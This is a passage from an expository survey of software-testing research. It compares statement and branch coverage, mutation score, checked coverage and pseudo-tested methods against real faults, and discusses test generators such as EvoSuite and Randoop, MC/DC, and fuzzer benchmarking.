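Just and colleagues used the benchmark to study what changes when a developer adds a test that exposes a fault. They compared the developers' suite with and without each such test. If the developer had strengthened an existing test instead of writing a new one, the suite without the stronger test contained the old version. This gave 480 pairs of suites for the 357 faults. They measured statement coverage and mutation score only in the classes (units of Java code) that the fix had changed.

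| | Mutation score rose | Mutation score did not rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage rose | 209 | 13 | 222 |
| Statement coverage did not rise | 153 | 105 | 258 |

In 258 of the 480 pairs (54%), the triggering test added no statement coverage. That test must have run the faulty code to expose the fault, so the rest of the suite had already run the same code without detecting the fault. This figure depends on where programmers made their mistakes, so an experiment on mutants could not have produced it.

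Not all of the other 222 tests exposed faults in code that no test had run. Some may have reached a new statement elsewhere in the same class, and others may have covered code that the fix added. Suppose a programmer corrects the forgotten 30 kg rule by adding a line that rejects heavier parcels. A test with a 31 kg parcel runs that line and so raises coverage of the fixed version. The faulty version has no such line, so its coverage report could not have shown that the test was missing. Just and colleagues calculated mutation scores on the fixed version, and if they also measured coverage there, the 46% includes cases like this.

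The 54% also depends on how much the suites already covered. These programs had mature suites with high coverage, and a triggering test cannot increase statement coverage if the suite already covers every statement. The figure also does not mean that covered code is as likely to contain a fault as uncovered code. If the suites covered 90% of the statements and the remaining faults were spread evenly, about 90% of the faults would be in covered code.

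Mutation score rose in 362 pairs (75%), including 59% of the pairs in which coverage did not rise. When coverage stayed the same, the increase was usually small, averaging two more mutants killed, compared with 28 when coverage rose. Similarly, the 10 kg test for the fee function kills one more mutant without raising coverage.

In a separate comparison, Just and colleagues used automatically generated suites for 194 of the faults. To control for coverage, they counted only mutants in code that both suites in a pair executed. For 182 faults, suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than suites that missed it. Without this control, mutation score correlated with fault detection significantly more strongly than statement coverage did in every program except Joda-Time. Papadakis and colleagues object that the experiment did not control for suite size.

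### Which faults escape covered code

For 95 of the 357 faults, no triggering test killed any additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined these faults by hand to find out why. Nearly all of them had also escaped coverage. Only 13 triggering tests raised coverage without raising the mutation score, so for at least 82 of the 95 faults, no triggering test raised statement coverage. The table combines some of their categories:

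| What was wrong | Faults |
|---|---|
| The algorithm needed modifying or rewriting | 37 |
| A statement that changes the order of execution, such as "return", was missing | 12 |
| A call had its arguments in the wrong order or left one out | 11 |
| The program called a similar but wrong method | 7 |
| The program contained code that should not have been there | 7 |
| A method call was missing, or the program read a value directly instead of through a method | 6 |
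| A calculation overflowed, rounded wrongly or mishandled a special value | 5 |
| The code was wrong only in a particular context | 4 |
| The program broke a rule that a library depends on | 3 |
| A constant or an entry in a table of data was wrong | 3 |

Tests can run the code containing several of the faults in defect benchmarks without exposing them. Commons Lang, a library of Java utilities, had a table for converting accented letters to codes for web pages, and the table paired one letter with another letter's code. Any test that uses the table may run the code that builds it, but only a test that looks up an affected letter can expose the mistake.

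Commons Math, a mathematics library, had a fault in code that checked whether either of two numbers was zero. The code multiplied the numbers and checked whether the product was zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 is too large to store and wraps round to zero, so the code wrongly concluded that one of the numbers was zero. The check gives the right answer for most pairs of numbers, so a test can cover that line without revealing the fault.

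Interactions between parts of a program can hide a fault in the same way. JFreeChart had a method that checked for missing data before counting categories, but one line elsewhere skipped this check and read the data directly. Other tests already killed every mutant in the method, so the triggering test did not raise the mutation score, even though only that kind of test exposed the unsafe line.

Missing cases include forgotten rules, like the 30 kg limit, and smaller omissions, like the missing "return" in another Commons Lang fault that let execution continue from one case into the next. Other tests could already have covered the code for both cases.

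The table has no row for boundary mistakes because mutants imitate them well, as in the fee function, so a test that exposes such a fault will usually kill a mutant too. When triggering tests did not raise coverage, the mutants they killed were more often changed comparisons, changed logical operators such as "and", and deleted statements. Just and colleagues suggest that tests can cover every statement without detecting some of these changes. They did not sort the remaining faults by type, so the counts in the table are not shares of all the faults that go undetected in covered code.

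### Correlations for two large Java systems

Another way to use real faults is to check whether test suites with higher coverage detect more of them. Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015) did this in *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, using 67 faults from HTTPClient, a web communication library, and 92 from Rhino, a JavaScript engine. Each system has more than 110,000 lines of code.

For each fault, they ran the test generator Randoop for five minutes on the fixed version. They kept the full suite and drew five smaller ones from it, containing between 0.2% and 10% of its tests. A suite counted as detecting the fault if it passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one. The table gives the correlation of three measures with detection:

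| Measure | HTTPClient | Rhino |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Statement coverage | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Branch coverage | 0.60 | 0.74 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but Kochhar and colleagues did not hold suite size fixed. Average suite size ranged from about 7 tests to about 4,000, and both coverage and detection should rise with size. In HTTPClient, the number of tests predicted detection better than coverage did.

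In Rhino, coverage was a much better predictor than suite size, but part of this difference may come from the correlation used, which measures how well a straight line fits the data. Each extra test adds less coverage as the suite grows. Going from about 8 tests to 203 raised average line coverage by 11 percentage points, while going from 203 to 4,059 raised it by only 10. The raw number of tests may therefore look like a worse predictor than it is.

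The experiment also provides little evidence about high coverage. On average, even the full suites covered only 37% of the lines in HTTPClient and 27% in Rhino. At those levels, many tests never reach the faulty code, so running more of the program can by itself improve a suite's chance of detecting the fault.

### Four criteria compared on C programs

*An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) compared statement coverage, branch coverage, weak mutation and strong mutation on 61 of the CoREBench faults, with suite size held fixed. A test weakly kills a mutant if it infects the program's state, so that the state differs from the original's immediately after the changed code runs. It strongly kills the mutant only if the difference also propagates to the output.

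The researchers first examined the "clean program assumption" that a suite has similar coverage on the faulty and fixed versions of a program. Many experiments measure coverage on the fixed version, but a developer looking for a fault has only the faulty one. The researchers found statistically significant differences between the two versions in 60% of cases for statement coverage, 66% for branch coverage, 74% for weak mutation and 86% for strong mutation. With 10,000 suites per fault, even a small difference can be significant, so these percentages alone do not show how much the choice of version matters.

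A more informative comparison is the number of faults for which at least one goal guarantees detection, meaning that every test in the pool that meets the goal also detects the fault. Chen and colleagues later introduced the term "probabilistic coupling", which is 1 for such goals.

| Criterion | Faults with such a goal in the faulty version | Faults with such a goal in the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
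| Statement coverage | 21 | 29 |
| Branch coverage | 29 | 37 |
| Weak mutation | 31 | 33 |
| Strong mutation | 53 | 53 |

Measuring coverage on the fixed version overstates how useful coverage would have been for finding the fault before the fix. One reason is that a fix may add code, such as the line that refuses heavy parcels, and any test that runs the new code detects the fault. For 40 of the 61 faults, the faulty version had no statement that always exposed the fault when run, so a suite could cover every statement and still miss the fault.

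Titcheu Chekam and colleagues then measured all four criteria on the faulty versions. For each fault and each of several fixed suite sizes, they drew 10,000 random suites and checked whether those with the highest coverage or mutation scores detected the fault more often. The table gives the results for suites containing 7.5% of the available tests. Random suites of that size detected the fault about 50% of the time.

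| Criterion | Detection rate in the top 20% | Detection rate in the top 10% | Detection rate in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| Branch coverage | 51% | 53% | 55% |
| Weak mutation | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Strong mutation | 55% | 63% | 67% |

Only strong mutation did significantly better than random suites, and only in the top 10% and top 5%. Its gain grew from about 5 percentage points in the top 20% to 18 in the top 5%. The researchers concluded that fault detection starts to rise significantly only at relatively high levels of attainment. Statement and branch coverage had gains of 4 and 5 points in the top 5%, which were not significant. With only 61 faults, these results do not rule out a small benefit.

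Coverage did poorly because many tests ran the faulty code without producing a wrong output. Weak assertions cannot explain the result, because the researchers used a nearly ideal oracle. They compared each test's output on the faulty and fixed versions and counted any visible difference as detection.

Coverage may still help more above some threshold. The suites contained at most 15% of the available tests, and the researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for statement and branch coverage might be higher than those suites could reach. Picking the best of many random suites is also a weaker use of coverage than building a suite to increase it. Chen and colleagues tried the latter on 231 Defects4J faults, and it beat random selection.

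### Tests written with knowledge of the fix

All these experiments depend on information a developer would not have had before finding the fault. In Defects4J, the developer typically wrote or strengthened the triggering test after learning what was wrong, and so could test the failing case directly.

For the C programs, Titcheu Chekam and colleagues used a tool that searches for inputs on which the faulty and fixed versions behave differently. They also wrote 96 tests by hand from the bug reports, so that every fault had at least five tests that detected it and five that did not. The 50% detection rate for random suites therefore reflects how they built the test pool, not how often ordinary tests would find these faults. The comparison between criteria is less affected, because the suites for all four criteria come from the same pool.

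Kochhar and colleagues' experiment has the same problem in a different form. Randoop ran on the fixed version and recorded that version's behaviour as correct. If it had run on the faulty version, it could have recorded the wrong result as the expected one, and the test would have passed for as long as the fault remained.

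## Code that tests run but do not check

In their experiment on C programs, Titcheu Chekam and colleagues counted a fault as detected whenever it visibly changed the output. An ordinary suite detects only faults that make an assertion fail or crash the program. The oracle gap is the difference between the code that tests run and the code in which they would detect faults. Deleting both assertions from the fee function's original suite leaves its coverage at 100% but lowers its mutation score from 60% to 0%, because none of the five mutants crashes the program.

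Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, measured this effect in eleven open-source Java projects. They switched off randomly chosen assertions in stages until none were left. The tests still evaluated each assertion's arguments, so they ran the same code and coverage did not change. In commons-cli, a library for processing command lines, the share of mutants that the suite detected fell from 90.6% to 48.6%. Detection fell in all eleven projects, but with every assertion off, the suites still detected between 10.0% and 59.6% of the mutants, mainly because some mutants made the program throw an exception.

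### Removing a method's whole body

Ordinary mutation testing can expose the oracle gap, but it creates many mutants, some of them equivalent to the original. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, used a cruder technique, extreme mutation, that needs at most two mutants per method:

1. Add logging to the program to record which methods each test calls.
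2. Run every test once, and set aside any that fail.
3. Remove the whole logic of one method. If the method returns nothing, empty its body. If it returns a number, a text or a truth value, make two mutants that each return a constant, such as 0 and 1.
4. Rerun the tests that call the method. If none of them fails on any of its mutants, the method is pseudo-tested.

They skip constructors, empty methods and one-line methods that only read or set a value. Their example of a pseudo-tested method adds to a number stored in its class. The number starts at 0, and the only test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. The test covers every statement and branch, but it would still pass if the method did nothing, because 0 is also even.

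The fee function is not pseudo-tested, because a version that always returns 0 fails the 12 kg test and one that always returns 1 fails both tests. The suite still misses the faulty comparison, so a function can avoid that label even when its tests miss a fault. If the suite had only the 3 kg test for a member, only the version that returns 1 would fail. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls such methods "partially-tested".

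Niedermayr and colleagues applied the technique to 14 Java projects. Six were libraries with unit tests, which run a small piece of code, such as one method or class. The other eight were systems with system tests, which run much of the program and check the end result.

| Type of test | Projects | Mean share of pseudo-tested methods | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 6 | 11.41% | 1.9% to 18.9% |
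| System tests | 8 | 35.48% | 6.4% to 71.4% |

They concluded that method coverage is a valid indicator of effectiveness for unit tests but not for system tests. The conclusion about unit tests rests on a lenient standard, since a method counts as tested if a single test fails when its entire body is removed. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of test type, because no project contributed both kinds of test and libraries may differ from whole systems in other ways.

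Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the study on 21 Java projects with a different tool, Descartes. *Descartes* (2018) presents the tool as a possible compromise between coverage, which assesses only test inputs, and ordinary mutation testing, which takes far more computation. All 21 projects had pseudo-tested methods, which made up 2,540 of the 28,808 methods analysed (9%). The share per project ranged from 1% to 46%, and 14 projects were at 7% or below. The project with the highest share was scifio, a library for scientific image formats. Most of its pseudo-tested methods belonged to one class that writes metadata into medical images, and the tests never checked the metadata.

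Ordinary mutants were also more likely to survive in pseudo-tested methods. The difference was smallest in pdfbox, a library for PDF files, where the suite killed 32% of the mutants in pseudo-tested methods and 68% of those in the other covered methods. But the two techniques can give different results for the same method. In jsoup, an HTML parser, the suite killed all 69 ordinary mutants of one method because each crashed the program, but no test failed when the method's body was removed.

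### Which pseudo-tested methods need better tests

Vera-Pérez and colleagues selected eight testing problems in seven of the projects and reported them to the developers. Seven were problems with the oracle, and one was a missing input. In commons-io, a test sent data through a method that should copy it to two output streams, then asserted that the streams were equal. With the method's body removed, both streams were empty, so the test still passed. In commons-codec, a test called a comparison method on a list of word pairs but asserted nothing about the results. When the researchers added the assertion, they found that the first pair in the list was wrong.

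Developers merged all the fixes the researchers submitted. When the researchers only described a problem, the developers agreed that it was relevant but did not always act on it.

The researchers then reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, who considered only 30 of the methods worth more testing. These 30 typically supported a core function, were widely used or validated inputs. The developers were willing to leave methods as they were if they formatted debugging messages, passed a call on to another method, contained generated code or seemed too simple to get wrong. Vera-Pérez and colleagues concluded that it would be unreasonable to require a project to have no pseudo-tested methods.

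The 30% figure reflects how developers wanted to spend their time, so a fault in the other 71 methods could still be harmful. Niedermayr and colleagues' earlier result was less reassuring. In 11 of their 14 projects, they rated more than half of the pseudo-tested methods as being of medium or high importance. But they judged importance from the methods' names, while the developers in the later study knew the code.

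### Following an assertion backwards

Extreme mutation changes the program to see whether any test fails. Schuler and Zeller (2011) proposed checked coverage, which leaves the program unchanged, in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*. It counts a statement only if the statement influenced a value that an assertion checked.

*Checked coverage* (2013) describes the calculation. A tool records a run of the tests and works backwards from the value in each assertion. It collects the statement that set the value, the statements that set the values used there, and the decisions that caused those statements to run. It continues until nothing is left to add. The result for each assertion is a dynamic backward slice. The checked coverage score is the number of statements on at least one slice divided by the number that could be on one.

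For the fee function's original two tests, the slices are:

| Statement | On the slice of the 12 kg test | On the slice of the 3 kg test |
|---|---|---|
| Set the fee to 5 | No | No |
| Decide whether the parcel is heavy | Yes | No |
| Set the fee to 12 | Yes | Not run |
| Decide whether the customer is a member | No | Yes |
| Set the fee to 0 | Not run | Yes |
| Return the fee | Yes | Yes |

The suite's checked coverage is 5/6, or 83%, because in both tests another line replaces the starting fee of 5 before an assertion checks the fee. Deleting the assertion from the 3 kg test would lower checked coverage to 3/6, and deleting both assertions would lower it to 0.

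However, the faulty weight decision is on a slice, so it counts as checked although neither test detects the fault. Even when a statement influences a checked value, some mistakes in the statement may not change that value.

Checked coverage is better at finding missing assertions than weak ones, as a parser in the Java library Jaxen shows. The only test that covered the parser gave it a list of expressions and ignored what it returned. Statement coverage of the parser was 83%, but checked coverage was 0%. According to Schuler and Zeller, adding one assertion that the result is not null raises checked coverage to 65%, although a parser could return nonsense and still pass.

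Schuler and Zeller evaluated checked coverage on seven open-source projects. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) reports that it was always lower than statement coverage, by an average of 24%. When Schuler and Zeller removed assertions, statement coverage, mutation score and checked coverage all fell, and checked coverage was the most sensitive. Statement coverage can fall because an assertion often calls the program in its arguments, and deleting the assertion deletes the call. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by keeping the arguments.

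Checked coverage is more sensitive to missing assertions partly because a suite without assertions has no slices, so its checked coverage must be zero, while its mutation score still includes mutants that crash the program. The result supports using checked coverage as a warning that assertions are missing, but it does not show that checked coverage predicts fault detection better than mutation score does.

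### Counting assertions

The number of tests in a suite may predict its effectiveness because more tests usually contain more assertions. Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, investigated this with five Java projects that had 5,892 test cases and 24,701 assertions in total. They built 6,700 suites in three ways. Some suites were random selections of tests. Others kept every test but only a random subset of the assertions, so only the number of assertions varied. For the rest, they sorted the tests into low, middle and high groups by assertion count and drew suites separately from each group.

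Zhang and Mesbah found that the number of assertions in a test suite and its checked coverage both correlated strongly with the share of mutants it killed. When they held checked coverage fixed, the correlation between statement coverage and the share of mutants killed dropped sharply.

Some of this was inevitable, since removing assertions from a fixed set of tests can hardly make the suite kill more mutants. Statement coverage may also affect fault detection through checked coverage, because a test has to run a statement before it can check the statement's effect.

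The projects' full suites differed in how much they relied on assertions:

| Project | Statement coverage | Checked coverage | Share of killed mutants that only assertions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFreeChart | 45% | 30% | 66% |
| Apache Commons Lang | 92% | 59% | 73% |
| Urban Airship | 72% | 53% | 28% |
| lambdaj | 93% | 65% | 35% |
| Asterisk-Java | 24% | 10% | 65% |

For the last column, Zhang and Mesbah removed all the assertions and measured how many mutants the tests still killed. In Urban Airship and lambdaj, crashes alone accounted for about two thirds of the kills. A suite can therefore have a respectable mutation score without checking many results.

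When developers shrink a test suite, a tool that keeps only enough tests to preserve coverage may discard the one test with a useful assertion. *How do assertions impact coverage based test suite reduction*, an experiment on ten Java projects from GitHub, found that a reduction method that takes assertions into account was more cost-effective than traditional reduction.

### Reversing one branch at a time

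More recent measures identify unchecked code in smaller parts of a program. Rahman and colleagues report that in 2023 Jain and colleagues combined coverage with mutation score, and Hossain and colleagues extended checked coverage from statements to branches. Rahman and colleagues' own tool, Veritas, works without slices. For each branch outcome that the tests take, it forces the decision to go the other way and reruns the tests that reached it. The outcome counts as checked if the program's path changes and a test that used to pass now fails.

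In the fee function, the original two tests check three of the four branch outcomes, missing only the false outcome of the weight decision. Forcing that decision to be true in the 3 kg test sets the fee to 12, but the customer is a member, so the fee becomes 0 anyway and the test passes. A stricter assertion would not help, because 0 is the right answer. The suite needs a test with a light parcel for a non-member.

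Across the eleven projects, the tests covered 32,944 branch outcomes in the compiled code. For 18.2% of them, reversing the decision changed the path but made no test fail. Another 2.0% gave no clear result, often because the reversed decision kept a loop from ending. A third of the methods with every outcome covered still had at least one that the tests did not check. In one commons-cli method that builds a text description, the tests covered all eight outcomes but checked only one. The tests' assertions required only that the text exist and start with a certain prefix.

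The 18.2% includes outcomes with causes other than missing assertions. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of these outcomes, two from each project. In eleven, the program gave the same result with or without the change for the inputs in the tests, so detecting the change would require a different input. In another eight, the change did not affect any relevant result. One outcome was an artefact of the measurement, and only two involved a visible difference that no assertion checked. The sample is too small to estimate shares for all the outcomes, but it suggests that much of the gap between covered and checked code comes from poorly chosen inputs or harmless changes.

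The unchecked outcomes still helped identify weakly tested code. In every project, mutants were more likely to survive in code controlled by an unchecked outcome than in code controlled by a checked one. The share of places with at least one surviving mutant was 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points higher in the unchecked code. Rahman and colleagues used only mutants that left branch conditions unchanged, so they were not simply repeating the same experiment. However, they did not test real faults.

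They also compared Veritas with slicing on 8,419 outcomes in six projects. For 482 of the 2,531 outcomes that slicing classified as checked (19%), no test failed when the decision went the other way. For 4,763 outcomes that slicing did not classify as checked, a test did fail. Many of those decisions ran inside the assertion itself, which the slice does not cover, for instance in the code that compares two objects for equality.

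Slicing was also hard to run. Schuler and Zeller had expected it to take less computation than mutation testing because it needs only one run of the suite. Zhang and Mesbah found it so slow for large suites that they sliced each test once and combined the stored results. Rahman and colleagues used a 2021 slicer that gave no usable output for three of the eleven projects and needed up to 9.8 GB of memory on the others.

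### Snapshot tests and wrong expected values

A snapshot test checks a lot of output with little code. It saves the program's output, such as the contents of a web page, on its first run and fails on later runs if the output differs. Developers do not have to decide which values to check, so snapshots might close much of the oracle gap.

*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) compared the mutation scores of snapshot tests and other tests in the same 51 JavaScript projects. Among mutants in code that the tests ran, the median score was 52.2% for snapshot tests, 52.8% for the other tests and 68.4% for both together. Snapshot tests check more of the output but did not detect a larger share of mutants. They did often detect different ones. The two groups of tests covered partly different code and used different inputs, so these figures do not isolate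 the strength of the oracle.

Like Randoop's tests, a snapshot records whatever the program did, right or wrong. A snapshot of the faulty fee function's output for a 10 kg parcel and a non-member will fail when someone corrects the fault. The developer can then run a command to accept the new output, but doing so is safe only if someone reads the difference. Fujita and colleagues surveyed 60 developers, of whom 28.3% mentioned that large results are difficult to review or interpret and 21.7% mentioned false alarms.

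People can write wrong assertions by hand too. *State Field Coverage* (2025) notes that an oracle can misrepresent the developer's intent as well as check too little. This mistake can improve a test suite's score on measures of the oracle gap. Adding a test that expects a fee of 5 for the 10 kg parcel would raise the faulty function's checked coverage from 83% to 100%, because the line that sets the fee to 5 would influence an assertion. The test would also kill the mutant that changes "over 10" to "10 or more", even though that mutant is the correct program.

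## Test generators that maximise coverage

A tool can measure coverage without a specification of what the program should do, which makes coverage a convenient goal for test generators. Fraser and Arcuri (2015), in *1600 faults in 100 projects*, distinguish generators that look for behaviour that is wrong in any program, such as an unexpected crash, from those that produce a high-coverage suite and leave a developer to add the oracle.

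### How the generators work

Randoop builds tests for Java programs out of method calls. It picks a method at random, takes the arguments from call sequences it has already built, and runs the extended sequence. For example, it might create an empty list, extend that sequence by adding a number to the list, and extend it again by sorting the list. Randoop uses the result of each run to discard illegal or redundant tests (*TestMap*, 2026). Randoop has no coverage target and reaches new code only by trying many combinations.

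EvoSuite, also for Java, does have a target, which is branch coverage by default. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate suites, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. Coverage alone would be a poor guide for this search, because most small changes to a test leave coverage the same. EvoSuite therefore also uses the branch distance, which measures how close a test came to taking a branch it missed. For the true outcome of the faulty decision "weight > 10", the distance for a parcel of up to 10 kg is

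d = 10 − weight + 1

The added 1 keeps the distance above zero at exactly 10 kg, where the decision is still false. In EvoSuite's whole-suite search, the score to minimise is

fitness = methods never called + Σ d_b / (d_b + 1)

where the sum runs over all branch outcomes and d_b is the smallest distance that any test achieves for outcome b. Dividing by d_b + 1 keeps each term below 1, so that a decision about large numbers does not swamp the rest. A missed outcome counts as a full 1 if its decision has run fewer than two times, since one run can take only one of the two outcomes.

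Suppose a suite for the faulty fee function contains a 3 kg parcel for a member and a second parcel for a non-member:

| Weight of the second parcel | Branch coverage | Smallest distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 3/4 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 9 kg | 3/4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 kg | 3/4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 11 kg | 4/4 | 0 | 0 |

The first three suites have equal coverage, but the fitness function guides the search towards heavier parcels and past the fault. Of these four weights, only 10 kg gives a wrong fee, but EvoSuite ranks 11 kg higher because it completes the coverage. The `member` decision provides no such guidance, because a Boolean value can't be close to the required one.

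When EvoSuite reaches full coverage or runs out of time, it removes tests and statements not needed to keep the coverage it has reached. It then adds assertions, choosing them by how many mutants they expose.

Coverage-guided fuzzers work on whole inputs such as files or network messages. A fuzzer starts with some sample inputs, called seeds, changes one of them at random, and runs the program on the result. If the run takes a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer keeps the new input to change further later. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, keeps a table of the pairs of consecutive jumps the program has made and looks for new entries. The oracle is a crash or a failed check inserted by a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to the program for errors such as reading beyond the end of an array.

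### Assertions that record a fault as correct

EvoSuite has no specification to work from, so its assertions record whatever the program does, as Randoop's tests and snapshots do. Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) explain in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* that the tester has to correct the assertions if the program is wrong.

These assertions can detect later changes even if nobody corrects them, which is why developers call them regression assertions. Fuzzers don't record wrong results because they record no results at all, so they would never detect a wrong delivery fee.

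### How many real faults generated suites find

Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, tried Randoop, EvoSuite and a commercial tool, Agitar, on the 357 faults in Defects4J. They generated tests from the fixed version of each program, so the assertions recorded correct behaviour, and then ran those tests on the faulty version. According to the summary in *Paper Reading Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults* (2022), they generated ten suites per tool for each fault and removed tests that also failed on the fixed version.

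Together, the suites detected 55.7% of the faults, but only 19.9% of the individual suites detected one. If each of 30 suites had an independent 19.9% chance of detecting a fault, almost no fault would have escaped all of them. The faults must therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. About 44% escaped every suite, and an average suite had roughly a 36% chance of detecting any one of the rest. A developer who runs one tool once can expect a detection rate closer to 19.9%, and even that assumes the code is still correct when the tool runs.

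Some suites missed a fault because they never ran the faulty code, but Shamshiri and colleagues also found that suites with high coverage could still miss the fault. Sometimes the wrong state did not reach an output, or the generated assertions were not sensitive enough to detect it. Other faults depended on outside factors such as the date. *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (2020) adds that the tools detected more faults through assertions than by other means, so weak assertions made them miss many faults.

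The same work reports an industrial experiment by Almasi and colleagues with 25 real faults from one company's system. EvoSuite, the tool that aims for coverage, detected 56.4% of them, and Randoop detected 38.0%. The two tools differ in too many other ways to credit the gap to coverage alone. In *Detecting Real Faults in the Gson Library Through Search-Based Unit Test Generation*, Gay found that EvoSuite's tests detected seven of 16 faults in Gson, a Java library for JSON data.

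False alarms are another obstacle to using these tools in companies. One of EvoSuite's developers illustrates the problem in *An Experience Report On Applying Software Testing Academic Results In Industry* (2019). EvoSuite writes about 14 tests per class, so if 1% of them failed for no good reason, a system of 1,000 classes would start with about 140 useless failures.

### Testers with and without EvoSuite

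Fraser and colleagues ran two controlled experiments to measure what happens when people can correct the assertions. The 97 participants, most of them students, tested Java classes for an hour each. Every class contained five seeded faults, ranging from easy to hard to detect. Some participants wrote their tests by hand, while others began with a suite from EvoSuite and could edit, delete and add tests. Participants had documentation describing what the class should do, but no coverage tool.

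The table gives averages for the three classes in the first experiment, which had 49 participants. Option represents a command-line option, Rational a fraction, and DocType a declaration at the start of an XML document. A "wrong test" is one that fails on the correct version of the class.

| Class | Method | Statement coverage | Seeded faults found | Wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | EvoSuite | 91% | 0.4 | 8.5 |
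| Option | By hand | 38% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Rational | EvoSuite | 98% | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Rational | By hand | 91% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| DocType | EvoSuite | 33% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| DocType | By hand | 36% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

On Option, EvoSuite users had more than twice the statement coverage and four times the branch coverage of the others, but found fewer faults. Across Fraser and colleagues' two experiments, using EvoSuite did not measurably increase the number of faults testers found.

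Judging by the wrong tests, one reason is that EvoSuite ran on the faulty class, so whenever a generated test triggered a seeded fault, its assertion recorded the faulty result. The test would then pass on the faulty class and fail on the correct one, so a participant who left the assertion unchanged had covered the fault and exposed its effect without finding it. Participants also spent most of their time working out what the generated tests did.

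The first experiment shows that a very large gain in coverage can come with no visible gain in faults found. These results don't show that the tool has no effect on fault detection, however. Each combination of class and method had only six to nine participants, who were testing unfamiliar code, so a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### Suites generated for a criterion against random suites

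People and regression assertions complicate the comparison. Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, removed both by giving every test suite the correct expected values. They used seven systems of the kind that safety rules cover: four from avionics, a model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump.

The researchers generated tests with a model checker, a tool that searches for a counterexample to a stated property. If the property is that no input meets a given coverage goal, the counterexample is a test that meets that goal. This guarantees the highest coverage the program allows. They then reduced each suite while preserving its coverage and compared it with random suites of equal size. They measured size in execution steps rather than number of tests because the random tests were longer.

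The table gives the median share of mutants that the suites killed, out of about 250, when the oracle checked only the program's outputs. Observable MC/DC adds to MC/DC the requirement that each condition's effect have a path to an output.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Generated for Observable MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 90.1% |
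| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 12.1% |
| Infusion alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 15.4% |

In all four avionics systems, test suites generated for MC/DC killed fewer mutants than random suites. Suites generated for decision coverage, which is similar to branch coverage, killed fewer still. In the first cockpit display, they killed 13.1% of the mutants, while random suites killed 32.2%.

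The result was the opposite in the other three systems. Random inputs seldom reached much of their code, covering at most about 70% of the decision goals in the alarm system, so a generator that could target that code had a large advantage. Theory also favours coverage in this situation. Even so, the suites generated for MC/DC missed more than half of the mutants in these systems.

#### Program structure and the oracle

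MC/DC does badly in the avionics systems partly because the effect of a condition can disappear before it reaches an output. How easily this happens depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl drew attention to this weakness in 2008. Take the decision "a and (b or c)", which needs four tests for MC/DC. A programmer could split it into two lines:

```
x = b or c
output = a and x
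```

The two versions compute the same thing, but three tests now satisfy MC/DC because each line has only two conditions. In the notation used earlier, FTF, TFF and TFT are enough. In FTF, b makes x true, but the output is false whatever x is because a is false.

If the programmer forgot b and wrote "x = c", all three tests would still produce the right output, so the suite would miss the fault despite achieving full MC/DC. For the single-line version, MC/DC requires the test TTF, which catches the fault. Observable MC/DC requires that test for the split version too, because b has to affect the output, not just x.

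A stronger oracle would also catch the fault, since x is wrong in the first test. Gay and colleagues repeated their comparison with an oracle that checks every internal variable. The suites generated for MC/DC then killed 100% of the mutants in the vertical flight guidance system, while random suites killed 96.4%. The MC/DC suites still did worse than random suites in two of the four avionics systems, but by at most 9 percentage points. Testers seldom have such an oracle, since someone must specify the right value of every variable at every step.

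Observable MC/DC fixes most of the problem even when the oracle checks only outputs. With that oracle, suites generated for Observable MC/DC detected more mutants than random suites of equal size in all seven systems. However, the criterion is harder to satisfy than MC/DC, and its suites still missed most of the mutants in two systems.

### Ranking fuzzers by coverage

Researchers comparing fuzzers often report how much code each one covered, because a new fuzzer may find no bugs in the programs they try. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this practice with ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, running each combination 20 times for 23 hours each. They grouped 341,595 bug reports into 235 distinct bugs.

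The number of branches covered and the number of bugs found had an average rank correlation of 0.91. But this correlation was measured over time for each fuzzer, and neither number can fall during a run. Running time therefore has the same effect here as suite size had in the earlier experiments, so a high correlation was to be expected.

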